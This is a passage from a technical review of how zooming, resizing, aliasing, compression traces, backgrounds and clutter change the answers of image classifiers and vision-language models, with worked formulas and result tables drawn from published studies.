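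Researchers disagree about why zooming helps. A crop removes the background and also spreads the object over more visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its input. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) separates these effects by removing the background while keeping the object at its original token density. On object benchmarks, the target's size predicted whether enlarging the same pixels was enough.

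Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express the size of the object as the number of tokens along its side:

S = (side of the object in original pixels × scale of the resizing) / (side of a token in pixels)

In one architectural drawing, a 74-pixel symbol shrank to about 13 pixels, or 0.40 of the width of a 32-pixel token. Across 12 models, splitting a picture without shrinking any part of it increased the share of objects found, on average, wherever the objects were less than 1.5 tokens wide. Splits that shrank the objects lowered that share in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data.

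Accuracy depends on how much a model has to search as well as on size. When Shi and colleagues put eight tiles in one request and kept S unchanged, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found on 14 drawings fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The task was to find every copy of a symbol, which takes more searching than naming one prominent object, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary classification.

Zooming on every question takes time and computation, so some methods zoom only when the first answer seems doubtful. *SEE* (Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis, 2026) describes a model that, when its confidence is low, proposes regions of the image, answers again on enlarged crops, and combines the answers in a vote weighted by confidence. This raised accuracy by 2.3 to 13.1 points on benchmarks of small objects. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) describes an earlier cropping method that also improved answers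 about small details without reducing accuracy on larger objects.

Using a confidence threshold to decide when to split a photograph into tiles only works if the model reports low confidence when it misses a detail. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. For these questions, 43–48% of the Gemini models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100, compared with 5–9% of Claude's. When tiling was used only after a low-confidence answer, Claude scored within 1.4 points of its result with constant tiling, while the Gemini models scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below theirs.

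A crop can also show the wrong region. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) reports failures of this kind, where the question gave too little guidance, and others where the crop showed a plausible region but the model still answered incorrectly. In Vohra and Xu's tests, each model got between 8 and 37 answers right on the whole photograph but wrong with tiles, though some of those reversals could be due to chance.

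## How resizing, cropping and compression change the answer

The software that prepares a photograph for a classifier changes the apparent size of a whippet in it, however well the photographer framed the dog. Standard software does this differently in training and testing, so the dog is usually larger in the images the network receives during training.

### Why objects are larger in training

Most training programs use random resized crops, which means they cut a region of random size and position from each picture and resize it to the network's input size. This gives the network many views of the same object. At test time, the software resizes the whole picture and keeps the centre crop. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how much an object's size differs between the two procedures.

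Take a square photograph N pixels on a side, with an object r pixels wide. Let σ be the side of the random region as a fraction of N, T the training crop's size after resizing, and R the size to which the test software resizes the whole picture. Training stretches or shrinks σ × N pixels to T, and testing shrinks N pixels to R, so

apparent size in training = r × T / (σ × N)

apparent size in testing = r × R / N

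Dividing the second line by the first cancels r and N:

test size / training size = σ × R / T

The formula doesn't include the centre crop because cutting pixels off the edges leaves the object's size unchanged. In the standard settings T is 224 and R is 256, so R / T is 1.14. Suppose the whippet is 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 500 by 500. The test software shrinks it to 51 pixels. In training, if the random region is half as wide as the photograph, the whippet ends up 90 pixels wide. The ratio of its test size to its training size is therefore 0.5 × 1.14, or 0.57.

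To get the average ratio, we need the average of σ. The software picks the region's area at random, with every value from about 8% to 100% of the picture equally likely. The area is σ² as a fraction of the picture, so σ runs from 0.28 to 1, and larger values are more common than smaller ones:

average σ = (2/3) × (1³ − 0.28³) / (1² − 0.28²) = 0.71

Multiplying by 1.14 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues round to 0.80. On average, an object in a test is about four fifths as wide as the same object in training. The ratio varies widely between crops, from 0.32 for the smallest regions to 1.14 for the whole picture. In about a quarter of training crops, σ exceeds 0.875 and the object is smaller than in the test. The network therefore sometimes trains on objects at their test size, but more often on larger ones.

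### Testing at a larger size

Cancelling an average ratio of 0.8 means enlarging objects in the test by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which turns an input of 224 pixels into one of 280. Touvron and colleagues enlarged the picture and the centre crop together, so the crop still covered the same part of the scene. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at 224 and 78.4% at 288, although nothing in the network had changed. These are its top-1 accuracies, in per cent, for several combinations of training and test size:

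| Test size, in pixels | Trained at 128 | Trained at 160 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48.3 | 40.1 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 69.6 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 65.8 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

For every training size in the table, the network did best when the test images were larger than the training images. For tests at 224 pixels, training at 160 worked slightly better than training at 224. Using the same image size in training and testing therefore doesn't ensure that the network sees objects at the same size.

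A larger test input also contains more detail, which could raise accuracy by itself. To check this, Touvron and colleagues trained networks on regions of a fixed size instead of random resized crops. The network trained this way at 128 pixels scored 70.8% when tested at 128, 72.4% at 160 and 69.8% at 224. With random resized crops, accuracy was 2.4 points higher at 224 than at 128. The researchers conclude that random resized crops cause most of the effect. The change in the best test size supports this conclusion, but the 1.6-point gain at 160 without those crops suggests that extra detail contributes too.

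These are results for mostly sharp pictures, and the VGG-16 tests showed that enlarging can do serious harm to blurred ones.

### What a larger input does to the last layers

A larger input also gives ResNet-50 more values to average near the end of the network. Its last convolutional layer produces 2,048 grids of numbers, each recording how strongly one feature responds at different places in the picture. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and the final layer turns the 2,048 means into class scores. Each grid has 2 × 2 values when the input is 64 pixels wide, 7 × 7 at 224 pixels and 14 × 14 at 448 pixels.

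The network averages each feature across the image before passing it to the final layer. A smaller image gives it fewer values to average, so the averages vary more. When Touvron and colleagues tested at 64 pixels, 29.8% of the averages were exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at 224, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. A larger image produces fewer very low or very high averages. Either way, the final layer receives values unlike those it was trained on. This partly explains why the network trained at 224 pixels did worse at 448 than at 288, though at 448 the objects were also larger than in most training crops.

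Fine-tuning corrects this with relatively little computation. Touvron and colleagues retrained only the final layer and the last batch normalisation, which rescales the features just before pooling, on centre crops of the new size. At 384 pixels, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.0%, and retraining the final layer alone gave 78.9%. Rescaling all the means with one formula did not improve on the untuned network, perhaps because different features need different corrections. The whole procedure took 151.5 hours on one graphics processor. Training at 384 pixels from the start took 348.5 hours and reached only 78.2%.

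The benefit shrinks for larger networks. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, applied the correction to the EfficientNet family. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.3% for the smallest network, B0, but only from 85.2% to 85.3% for the larger B7, a gain no bigger than the difference of about 0.1 points between repeated training runs. On the newer photographs of ImageNetV2, B0 gained 2.3 points and B7 lost 0.3. For B0 and ResNet-50, at least, matching the apparent size of objects and then adapting the last layers removes a source of mistakes.

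### How shrinking creates false patterns

Accuracy changes unevenly with input size. When Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test input one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated, with drops at multiples of 32 pixels, where the grids in the last layers change size. A one-pixel change can be enough to change the label a classifier gives a photograph.

Resizing can change a classifier's answer through aliasing, in which shrinking an image turns fine detail into a false coarse pattern. For example, keeping every second pixel of a row of black and white stripes, 0 100 0 100 0 100, leaves solid black, 0 0 0. If the camera had pointed one pixel to the side, the row would have started with 100 and shrunk to solid white. A grid that keeps every second pixel can only represent patterns that repeat every four original pixels or more. Smoothing the row first avoids the problem, because averaging each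 pair of neighbours gives 50 everywhere, wherever the stripes start.

Software that resizes photographs can smooth them first, but many convolutional networks also shrink their own internal grids, and they usually do so without smoothing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, a common shrinking step that keeps the larger of two neighbouring values and then moves on two places:

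| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Max-pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Max-pooling with smoothing | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

Without smoothing, shifting the input by one position changes the output from alternating values to a constant. Smoothing after taking the maximum and before discarding every second value makes the two outputs differ much less, though they still aren't identical.

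A network with several such layers is guaranteed to give exactly the same answer only for shifts that are multiples of its total shrinking factor. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) puts that factor at 60 for the network InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 possible shifts, and the network has to learn to tolerate the rest.

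### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 random ImageNet validation images to measure how well several convolutional networks had learned to ignore small shifts and changes in size. In one test they took a random crop and moved it one pixel diagonally. In others they shrank the whole picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a larger black square, and either moved it one pixel or enlarged it from 100 pixels to 101.

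With ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift changed the top-1 label for 5% to 14% of pictures in the tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks. With small pictures on a black background, the range was 11% to 29% for the same networks, and across all the tests the figure approached 30%. Every picture received the same kind of small change, and nobody searched for a harmful shift. A changed label isn't always a new mistake, because a network can switch from one wrong answer to another or from a wrong answer to the right one.

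Because small pictures surrounded by black are unlike anything in normal training, Azulay and Weiss also varied the size of the embedded picture. A one-pixel change altered about 30% of labels when the picture was near 100 pixels, and about 10% when it was near 220 pixels, close to the normal input. They then used ordinary crops and measured how closely each picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. A classifier is therefore more likely to change its label for a distant whippet among other objects than for a close-up of one.

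This also explains why processing training and test pictures the same way does not solve the problem. Random crops already give the network many slightly shifted versions of each training picture, but it learns to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training pictures.

### Smoothing inside the network

Zhang built smoothing into the shrinking steps of several networks and retrained them. This table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with the version that has the widest of his three filters, five positions across. All figures are per cent:

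| Measure | Ordinary | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy on clean images | 76.16 | 77.04 |
| Pictures with the same label after two random shifts | 89.20 | 91.31 |
| Label changes between frames as the scale varies | 11.32 | 9.45 |
| Error rate, JPEG compression | 46.32 | 42.84 |
| Error rate, defocus | 61.40 | 60.31 |
| Error rate, motion blur | 61.43 | 61.60 |
| Error rate, zoom blur | 63.93 | 61.25 |

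Smoothing removed about a fifth of the disagreements between shifted pictures. Moving to ResNet-101, a network twice as deep, raised agreement by only 0.6 points. Smoothing also raised accuracy on clean images, which surprised Zhang because smoothing discards information.

The last four rows come from ImageNet-C. The gain of 1.1 points under defocus is close to the 0.9-point drop in error on clean images, so it may not reflect any special tolerance of blur. The gain of 3.5 points under JPEG compression is clearly larger. Strong compression adds false edges between small blocks of pixels, and smoothing inside the network probably keeps some of them from spreading to later layers.

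Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's smoothed networks and found only a partial improvement. A one-pixel shift still changed the label for about 15% of small embedded pictures and up to 20% of atypical ordinary crops. They explain that smoothing guarantees a stable result only if every later step is linear, meaning it only adds and scales values. Suppose smoothing and shrinking turn a single bright point into 0 4 4 0, and the same point shifted by one pixel into 1 6 1 0. Both rows add up to 8. If the next layer sets every value below 5 to zero, as networks routinely do with weak responses, the sums become 0 and 6. Whether this happens depends on the network's learned weights, so smoothing alone can't rule it out.

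A network that never shrinks its grids avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on very small pictures, and it tolerated every shift with about the same accuracy as a comparable network, but full-sized photographs would require too much computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes another solution, in which the network adaptively chooses which positions to keep. This gives perfect tolerance without smoothing, but the tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other.

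### Real camera movements and newer models

When a camera turns slightly, the picture loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the crop within a larger picture, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The models they tested included OpenCLIP; DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on pictures without labels; and AFC, a convolutional network built to tolerate circular shifts exactly. A circular shift moves pixels from one side of the picture to the other, which a turning camera doesn't do.

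The table gives the percentage of pictures affected by a one-pixel shift, using two measures. The first is whether the label changed. The second is whether the network picked a different picture as the most similar of about 1,300 others of the same class. "Worst" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts caused a change.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar picture, worst shift |
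|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation for about 40% of pictures in state-of-the-art models. That number comes from the last column, so it doesn't mean that 40% of labels change. Choosing among 1,300 pictures of one class is a very sensitive test, because many of them may be almost equally similar. For a random shift, fewer than 6% of labels changed in every model in the table. OpenCLIP was no steadier than the much older ResNet-50, so training on billions of pictures had not removed the weakness. (Shifman and Weiss classified OpenCLIP's pictures by comparing them with labelled ones, and the others with a trained final layer, which makes this comparison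 a little uneven.)

The last row shows the effect of their remedy. A program scores every possible smaller crop of the picture using only the crop's pixels, then sends the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, most of the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest. The scoring method doesn't have to detect the object, and even a fixed random filter works.

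This remedy needs no retraining, but it lowers accuracy. DINOv2 fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, and a small ConvNeXt from 78.3% to 72.9%. The method's guarantee also covers only shifts, not changes of scale, because even a slightly resized picture contains no identical crop.

### Processing and camera traces

Compression too light for people to notice can also affect the answer. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues studied 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). An encoder is the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. Twenty-four of the encoders came from vision-language models such as CLIP, 11 were trained on labelled pictures, and 12 were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on pictures alone.

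The researchers first tested whether the representation reveals how a picture had been processed. They varied the JPEG setting of ImageNet pictures (six options, all of fairly high quality), the level of sharpening (three), the size (three) or the resizing method (four). They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the representation. With the best vision-language encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time for compression, sharpening and size, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. The resizing method was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least.

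The representation also contains information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with records of the camera and its settings. People photograph different things with different cameras, so the subject of a picture could reveal the camera. To prevent this, they masked the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for an encoder to recognise the object, and tested on photographers whose pictures had not appeared in training. The corrected version of the paper applies the mask after cropping and gives every encoder the same crop size, unlike the 2025 conference version. From the remaining border, the linear classifier identified the maker among nine companies more than 20% of the time for every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

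### When the traces change the label

A representation can contain such information without causing any mistakes. To find out whether it does, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by comparing it with labelled pictures. On ImageNet, the ten most similar pictures voted on the label. On iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, the single most similar picture decided it. The researchers then varied which of the labelled pictures had the same processing as the test picture:

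| Pictures of the correct class | Pictures of other classes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing | Same processing | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
| Random mixture | Random mixture | Usually slightly lower |
| Same processing | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same processing | Lower for sensitive encoders |

An example with invented numbers shows why the last two rows differ from the others. Suppose a whippet photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to another whippet and 0.78 to an Italian greyhound, and shared compression adds 0.05 to a similarity score. The whippet scores higher if both candidates share the photograph's compression (0.85 to 0.83) or if neither does (0.80 to 0.78). But if only the greyhound shares it, the greyhound scores higher (0.83 to 0.80). A difference in processing therefore does little harm when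 it affects all classes equally, and much more when it favours the wrong class.

Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and size, while the method of resizing hardly mattered. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some networks trained on labels, mainly ConvNeXts. Most robustness tests apply the same processing change to every test picture, as in the second row, so they would miss most of this effect.

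To test the effect of camera type, the researchers used their own collection of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Recall is the share of searches in which the partner came first. When all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner, some encoders had nearly perfect recall. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query photograph, recall for such an encoder could fall below 0.85. Every encoder did worse in the second case, and recall dropped the most for vision-language encoders.

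A loss this large is striking, because two photographs of the same scene should be easier to match than two different dogs of one breed. But the test is an extreme case, because every wrong candidate was taken with the same type of camera as the query and the right one never was. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the lens, the sensor and the camera's own processing, and it compares pictures only with other pictures, not with written class names. A trace of compression would change CLIP's label only if it brought the picture closer to one class name than to another, which these experiments did not measure.

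### What the same processing can and cannot remove

Saving every picture in a collection with the same settings would recreate the baseline in the table only for differences introduced after the pictures were collected. Ramos and colleagues compressed files that had already been processed, and saving a file again does not restore what an earlier compression removed. Camera traces are even harder to equalise because they arise before there is a file to process. If an animal shelter photographed all its whippets with a phone and all its greyhounds with an old camera, identical JPEG settings would not make the two sets comparable. Photographing both breeds with both cameras would at least stop the camera from indicating the breed.

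Randomly altering images during training may also help. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blur. With these alterations, the model's representations contained much less information about compression, sharpening and resizing, and such processing affected the label much less. Information about the camera also decreased, but less consistently. Self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive, perhaps because they usually train with strong alterations of this kind. This can't be the only reason, however, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, trains without strong alterations and its representations still contain less information about JPEG compression than those of other models of its type.

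## How backgrounds and clutter mislead classifiers

Traces left by compression or a particular camera can change a classifier's answer without anyone noticing them. An object's surroundings are easy to see and usually carry much more information about its likely label. In the whippet photograph, the grass, the park bench and a date stamp in the corner can each change the answer for a different reason.

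In a photograph of a whippet with grass, a bench and a date stamp, the grass is context. Dogs often appear on grass, so it is evidence for "dog" even when the dog is hard to make out. The bench is clutter, a second object with its own class, and a classifier that must give one label may choose "bench" instead of "whippet". The date stamp is an artefact, like a ruler, a pen mark or printed text. Artefacts come from how people take or handle pictures, and any link between an artefact and the label depends on those habits.

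### Why training makes use of the background

Training adjusts a network to lower a quantity called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one picture is

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct label)

This formula does not depend on which part of the picture the evidence came from. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) point out that such losses do not explicitly encourage a network to ignore the background.

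Suppose a collection has equal numbers of whippet and Italian greyhound photographs, and grass appears in 90% of the whippet pictures and 10% of the greyhound pictures. Early in training, the network can't tell the dogs apart, so it gives each breed a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is 0.69. If it learns to give "whippet" a probability of 0.9 when there is grass and 0.1 when there isn't, its average loss drops to 0.33 and 90% of its answers are right. After it has learned the shapes of the two breeds, using the grass still lowers its average loss on pictures where the shape leaves some doubt.

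A classifier might learn to identify whippets only by the grass around them. The link between grass and whippets is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but does not define the breed. A test set from the same source would not expose this mistake, because grass predicts the breed just as well there. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a model can raise its test accuracy by using any correlation that also holds in the test set. Given a photograph of a whippet on a beach, however, the classifier that relies on grass alone would give the correct label a probability of only 0.1.

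### Nine classes with exchanged backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built a set of test pictures, ImageNet-9, to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. A program called GrabCut cut the objects out along their outlines, and the researchers went through the test pictures by hand to remove bad cut-outs. They then made several versions of each picture:

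| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same-class | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the same class |
| Random | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of a random class |
| Next-class | Cut out and pasted | From the next class on the list, so it never matches |
| Object only | Cut out | Black |
| Background only | Covered by repeated strips of the background | Unchanged |

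In these versions a whippet might appear on another dog's lawn, on the water behind a fish, or on plain black. The main score compares two of them:

background gap = accuracy on same-class pictures − accuracy on random pictures

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the originals correctly, 82.3% of the same-class pictures and 76.3% of the random ones. Its background gap, the difference between the last two figures, is 6.0 points. Accuracy fell 19.9 points from the originals to the random pictures, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the same class, such as a dog placed on another dog's background.

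Pasting leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background around the object, and the light on the dog may not match the new scene. Both pasted versions have these faults, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely cancels their effect.

The background-only pictures still contain some information about the object, because the covered area shows roughly how big it was. A network trained only on objects on a black background classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. This is another reason to compare pasted pictures with each other.

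Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes, using every ImageNet picture of those classes. The gaps ran from 6.0 to 13.6 points in the first case and from 12.6 to 22.0 in the second. Here are four of the ten, with accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Trained on | Originals | Same-class | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, a small network | ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
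| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The two ResNet-50s are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the one trained on nine classes has more than twice the gap between its accuracy on same-class backgrounds and on random ones. A larger gap does not necessarily mean more mistakes on unfamiliar backgrounds. The two networks do about equally well on random backgrounds, and nearly all the difference comes from the same-class pictures, where the nine-class network is 7.6 points better.

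Why the networks differ is still unclear. Xiao and colleagues found that training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. They tested this because narrower classes might force a network to rely on the object. Whippets and greyhounds, for example, both appear on grass, so a network might have to use the dog to distinguish them. Varying the amount of training data did not noticeably change the gap.

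### The most harmful backgrounds

Random backgrounds show the average effect. Xiao and colleagues also looked for harmful backgrounds, and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made the network return the background's class. The worst insect background made the network label 52% of non-insects as insects. Together, the insect backgrounds did this to 66.55% of non-insects.

These results come from searching for backgrounds that cause mistakes, and the more backgrounds a researcher tries on an object, the more likely it is that one of them changes the label. The same objection applies to choosing the best of 324 crops, although that search was for a right answer. Most insect backgrounds misled the network much less often than the worst few, and a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was still right on 75.6% of random backgrounds. The 87.5% figure means that most objects have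 at least one background that causes a mistake, which matters if somebody can choose the background to cause one. It doesn't measure how often ordinary surroundings mislead a classifier.

### What "needing" the background means

Xiao and colleagues also report that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted a picture in this group if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the version with a random background. For some of these pictures the background alone was enough, while others required both the object and the background.

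This definition compares the originals with pasted pictures, so it lacks the control that makes the background gap convincing. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on about 45,000 original ImageNet-9 pictures. The first column of figures below shows its accuracies in per cent, and the other two show those of networks trained on pasted pictures.

| Test pictures | Trained on originals | Trained on same-class backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
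|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.95 | 75.01 | 73.23 |
| Same-class | 73.80 | 74.40 | 71.33 |
| Random | 53.58 | 51.36 | 71.53 |
| Next-class | 48.77 | 45.41 | 71.09 |
| Object only | 63.23 | 61.65 | 74.89 |
| Background only | 40.54 | 41.58 | 14.62 |

Accuracy falls by 32.4 points when random backgrounds replace the originals. (The 35% is slightly higher because about 3% of the pictures changed from wrong to right.) Accuracy falls by 12.2 points even when the new background is from the right class, so the remaining 20.2 points depend on the background's class. About a fifth is therefore a better estimate than a third for the share of pictures the network gets wrong because of the background's class. This estimate applies to a network with little training data. For the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the corresponding figure is the 6.0-point gap.

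"Needed" is also too strong a word for some of the remaining pictures. The network scored nearly 10 points higher on objects against black than on objects against random backgrounds, so it must have recognised many objects on black that random backgrounds led it to misclassify. Each picture was also tested with only one random background, and a different one could have moved it into or out of the group.

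### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds in the training pictures are unrelated to the label, using them no longer lowers the loss. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds (last column of the table). Its accuracy varied by less than 4 points across the five versions that contain the object, and on backgrounds alone it did little better than guessing. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 18.0 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 when the background never matched the object.

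Training the network to ignore backgrounds lowered its accuracy on original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of this drop seems to come from training only on pasted pictures, which have rough edges and objects that do not quite fit their scenes. The network trained on same-class backgrounds (middle column) could still use the background's class, but its accuracy on the originals also fell, by 10.9 points. Losing background information accounts for only about 1.8 points more.

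Training on a larger number of unaltered photographs also helped. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set, with about four times as many pictures, scored 75.6% on random backgrounds and 96.3% on originals, beating the specially trained network on both. But it still had a gap of 14.3 points, while the specially trained network had almost none. The larger set is therefore the better choice for accuracy alone, but training on random backgrounds is better if answers must stay the same when the surroundings change. Training on a mixture of intact and altered pictures may avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

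Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, tried something similar. They randomly swapped backgrounds while training a ResNet-50, but only in the 8,781 training images with an exact outline of the object, fewer than 1% of ImageNet's. Accuracy on the ordinary validation images rose from 77.48% to 79.00%, with no sign of the 12.7-point loss, and the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 68.6% to 65.8%. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few images, and the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on its size.

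### Stronger networks and the background alone

Sehwag and colleagues studied the same question independently in 2020, with 32 networks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used 31,801 validation images in which the object filled between 5% and 70% of the frame. When they covered the object with a white patch, the networks still classified some pictures correctly, and the more accurate networks did so more often:

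| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy with the object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83.6 | 3.78 |
| ResNeXt-101, the largest version | 87.4 | 5.88 |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. These percentages are far below the roughly 40% that Xiao and colleagues found with backgrounds alone, mainly because a lawn can suggest that a photograph shows a dog but hardly ever which breed.

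Part of the rise in the last column may come from objects that the patch didn't cover. Sehwag and colleagues note that the annotators sometimes marked only some of the ants in a picture, which leaves ants in the background. To account for this, they compare every network with ResNet-18, assuming that such errors affect all networks equally. But a stronger network is more likely to recognise a small leftover ant, so the comparison can't remove the problem completely.

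The researchers also kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Accuracy fell, but less for the stronger networks. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better at classifying backgrounds alone and tend to have a smaller background gap.

Those trends are compatible because a network adds up evidence from the whole picture. In an invented example, a network scores a photograph of a dog in front of water, with positive scores favouring "dog" and negative ones "fish". In a weak network, the dog might contribute +2 and the water −3, so the answer is "fish". In a stronger one, the dog might contribute +8 and the water −4, so the answer is "dog". The stronger network gives the water more weight as evidence for "fish", but it has improved even more at recognising dogs.

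The size of the loss depends heavily on what replaces the background. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and 46% on textures. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% on white and 74% on textures. Neither replacement contains a scene that suggests a wrong class, so the additional loss on textures probably comes from the pattern, whose many edges the network may combine with the object's. The study has no equivalent of the same-class pictures, so these losses also include any damage from cutting out the objects.

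### Simpler and busier backgrounds

ImageNet-E avoids much of the cutting and pasting. Li and colleagues edited backgrounds with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. They added noise to a photograph and let the model remove it again. At every step they pushed the background towards more or less detail and put the object back using its outline. Their measure of detail comes from spatial frequencies:

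complexity = the sum of the strengths of all spatial frequencies in the picture

Dense foliage scores high on this measure and clear sky scores low. The set is based on 4,352 photographs of animals in 373 classes. Each photograph has 11 edited versions, some of which change the animal's size, position or direction instead of the background.

This table gives each network's accuracy on the unedited pictures and the number of points it lost after each edit. For "No edit", the researchers added and removed noise without steering the background, which shows how much the procedure alone lowers accuracy.

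| Network | Unedited | No edit | Simpler | Busier | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 95.38 | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 10.98 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 |

Li and colleagues report that busier backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across seven networks. Simpler backgrounds lowered it by 6.2 points on average, and the editing procedure alone by 1.3. A large part of the loss therefore comes from changing the familiar background in either direction, since simpler backgrounds should have helped if busy ones did harm only by hiding the animal. The added detail accounts for perhaps 3 points, the difference between busier and simpler backgrounds.

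The edits can do much more harm when they are designed to cause mistakes. When Li and colleagues steered the diffusion model towards backgrounds that confuse a classifier, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 29.92 points. As in ImageNet-9, the worst backgrounds reduce accuracy far more than typical ones.

The more accurate networks in the table lost less accuracy, as in the two studies from 2020. CLIP, which classified images using written class names, started at 80.01% accuracy and lost 15.28 points on busier backgrounds, more than any of the networks above.

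### Clutter and inserted objects

Clutter adds evidence for another class, even if the object is clear. In a ResNet, this can change the label because average pooling keeps only the mean of each feature's 49 values. Suppose a feature typical of whippets has the value 8 at the six positions where the dog is, and a feature typical of benches has the value 5 at twelve positions. Both are zero elsewhere. The means are 0.98 for the whippet and 1.22 for the bench. If the final layer weights both features equally, the label becomes "park bench", although the dog produced a stronger response at each of its positions.

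Because ImageNet allows only one label per picture, clutter is easier to study with an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and names it. Adding an elephant to a picture of a room should not stop the detector from finding a chair.

To test an object detector, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many places in a picture of a living room. At some places the detector missed the elephant completely, and at one it reported a chair. The detector's labels also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. It no longer reported a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

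To find out how common such changes are, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They paired boxes of the same class and calculated

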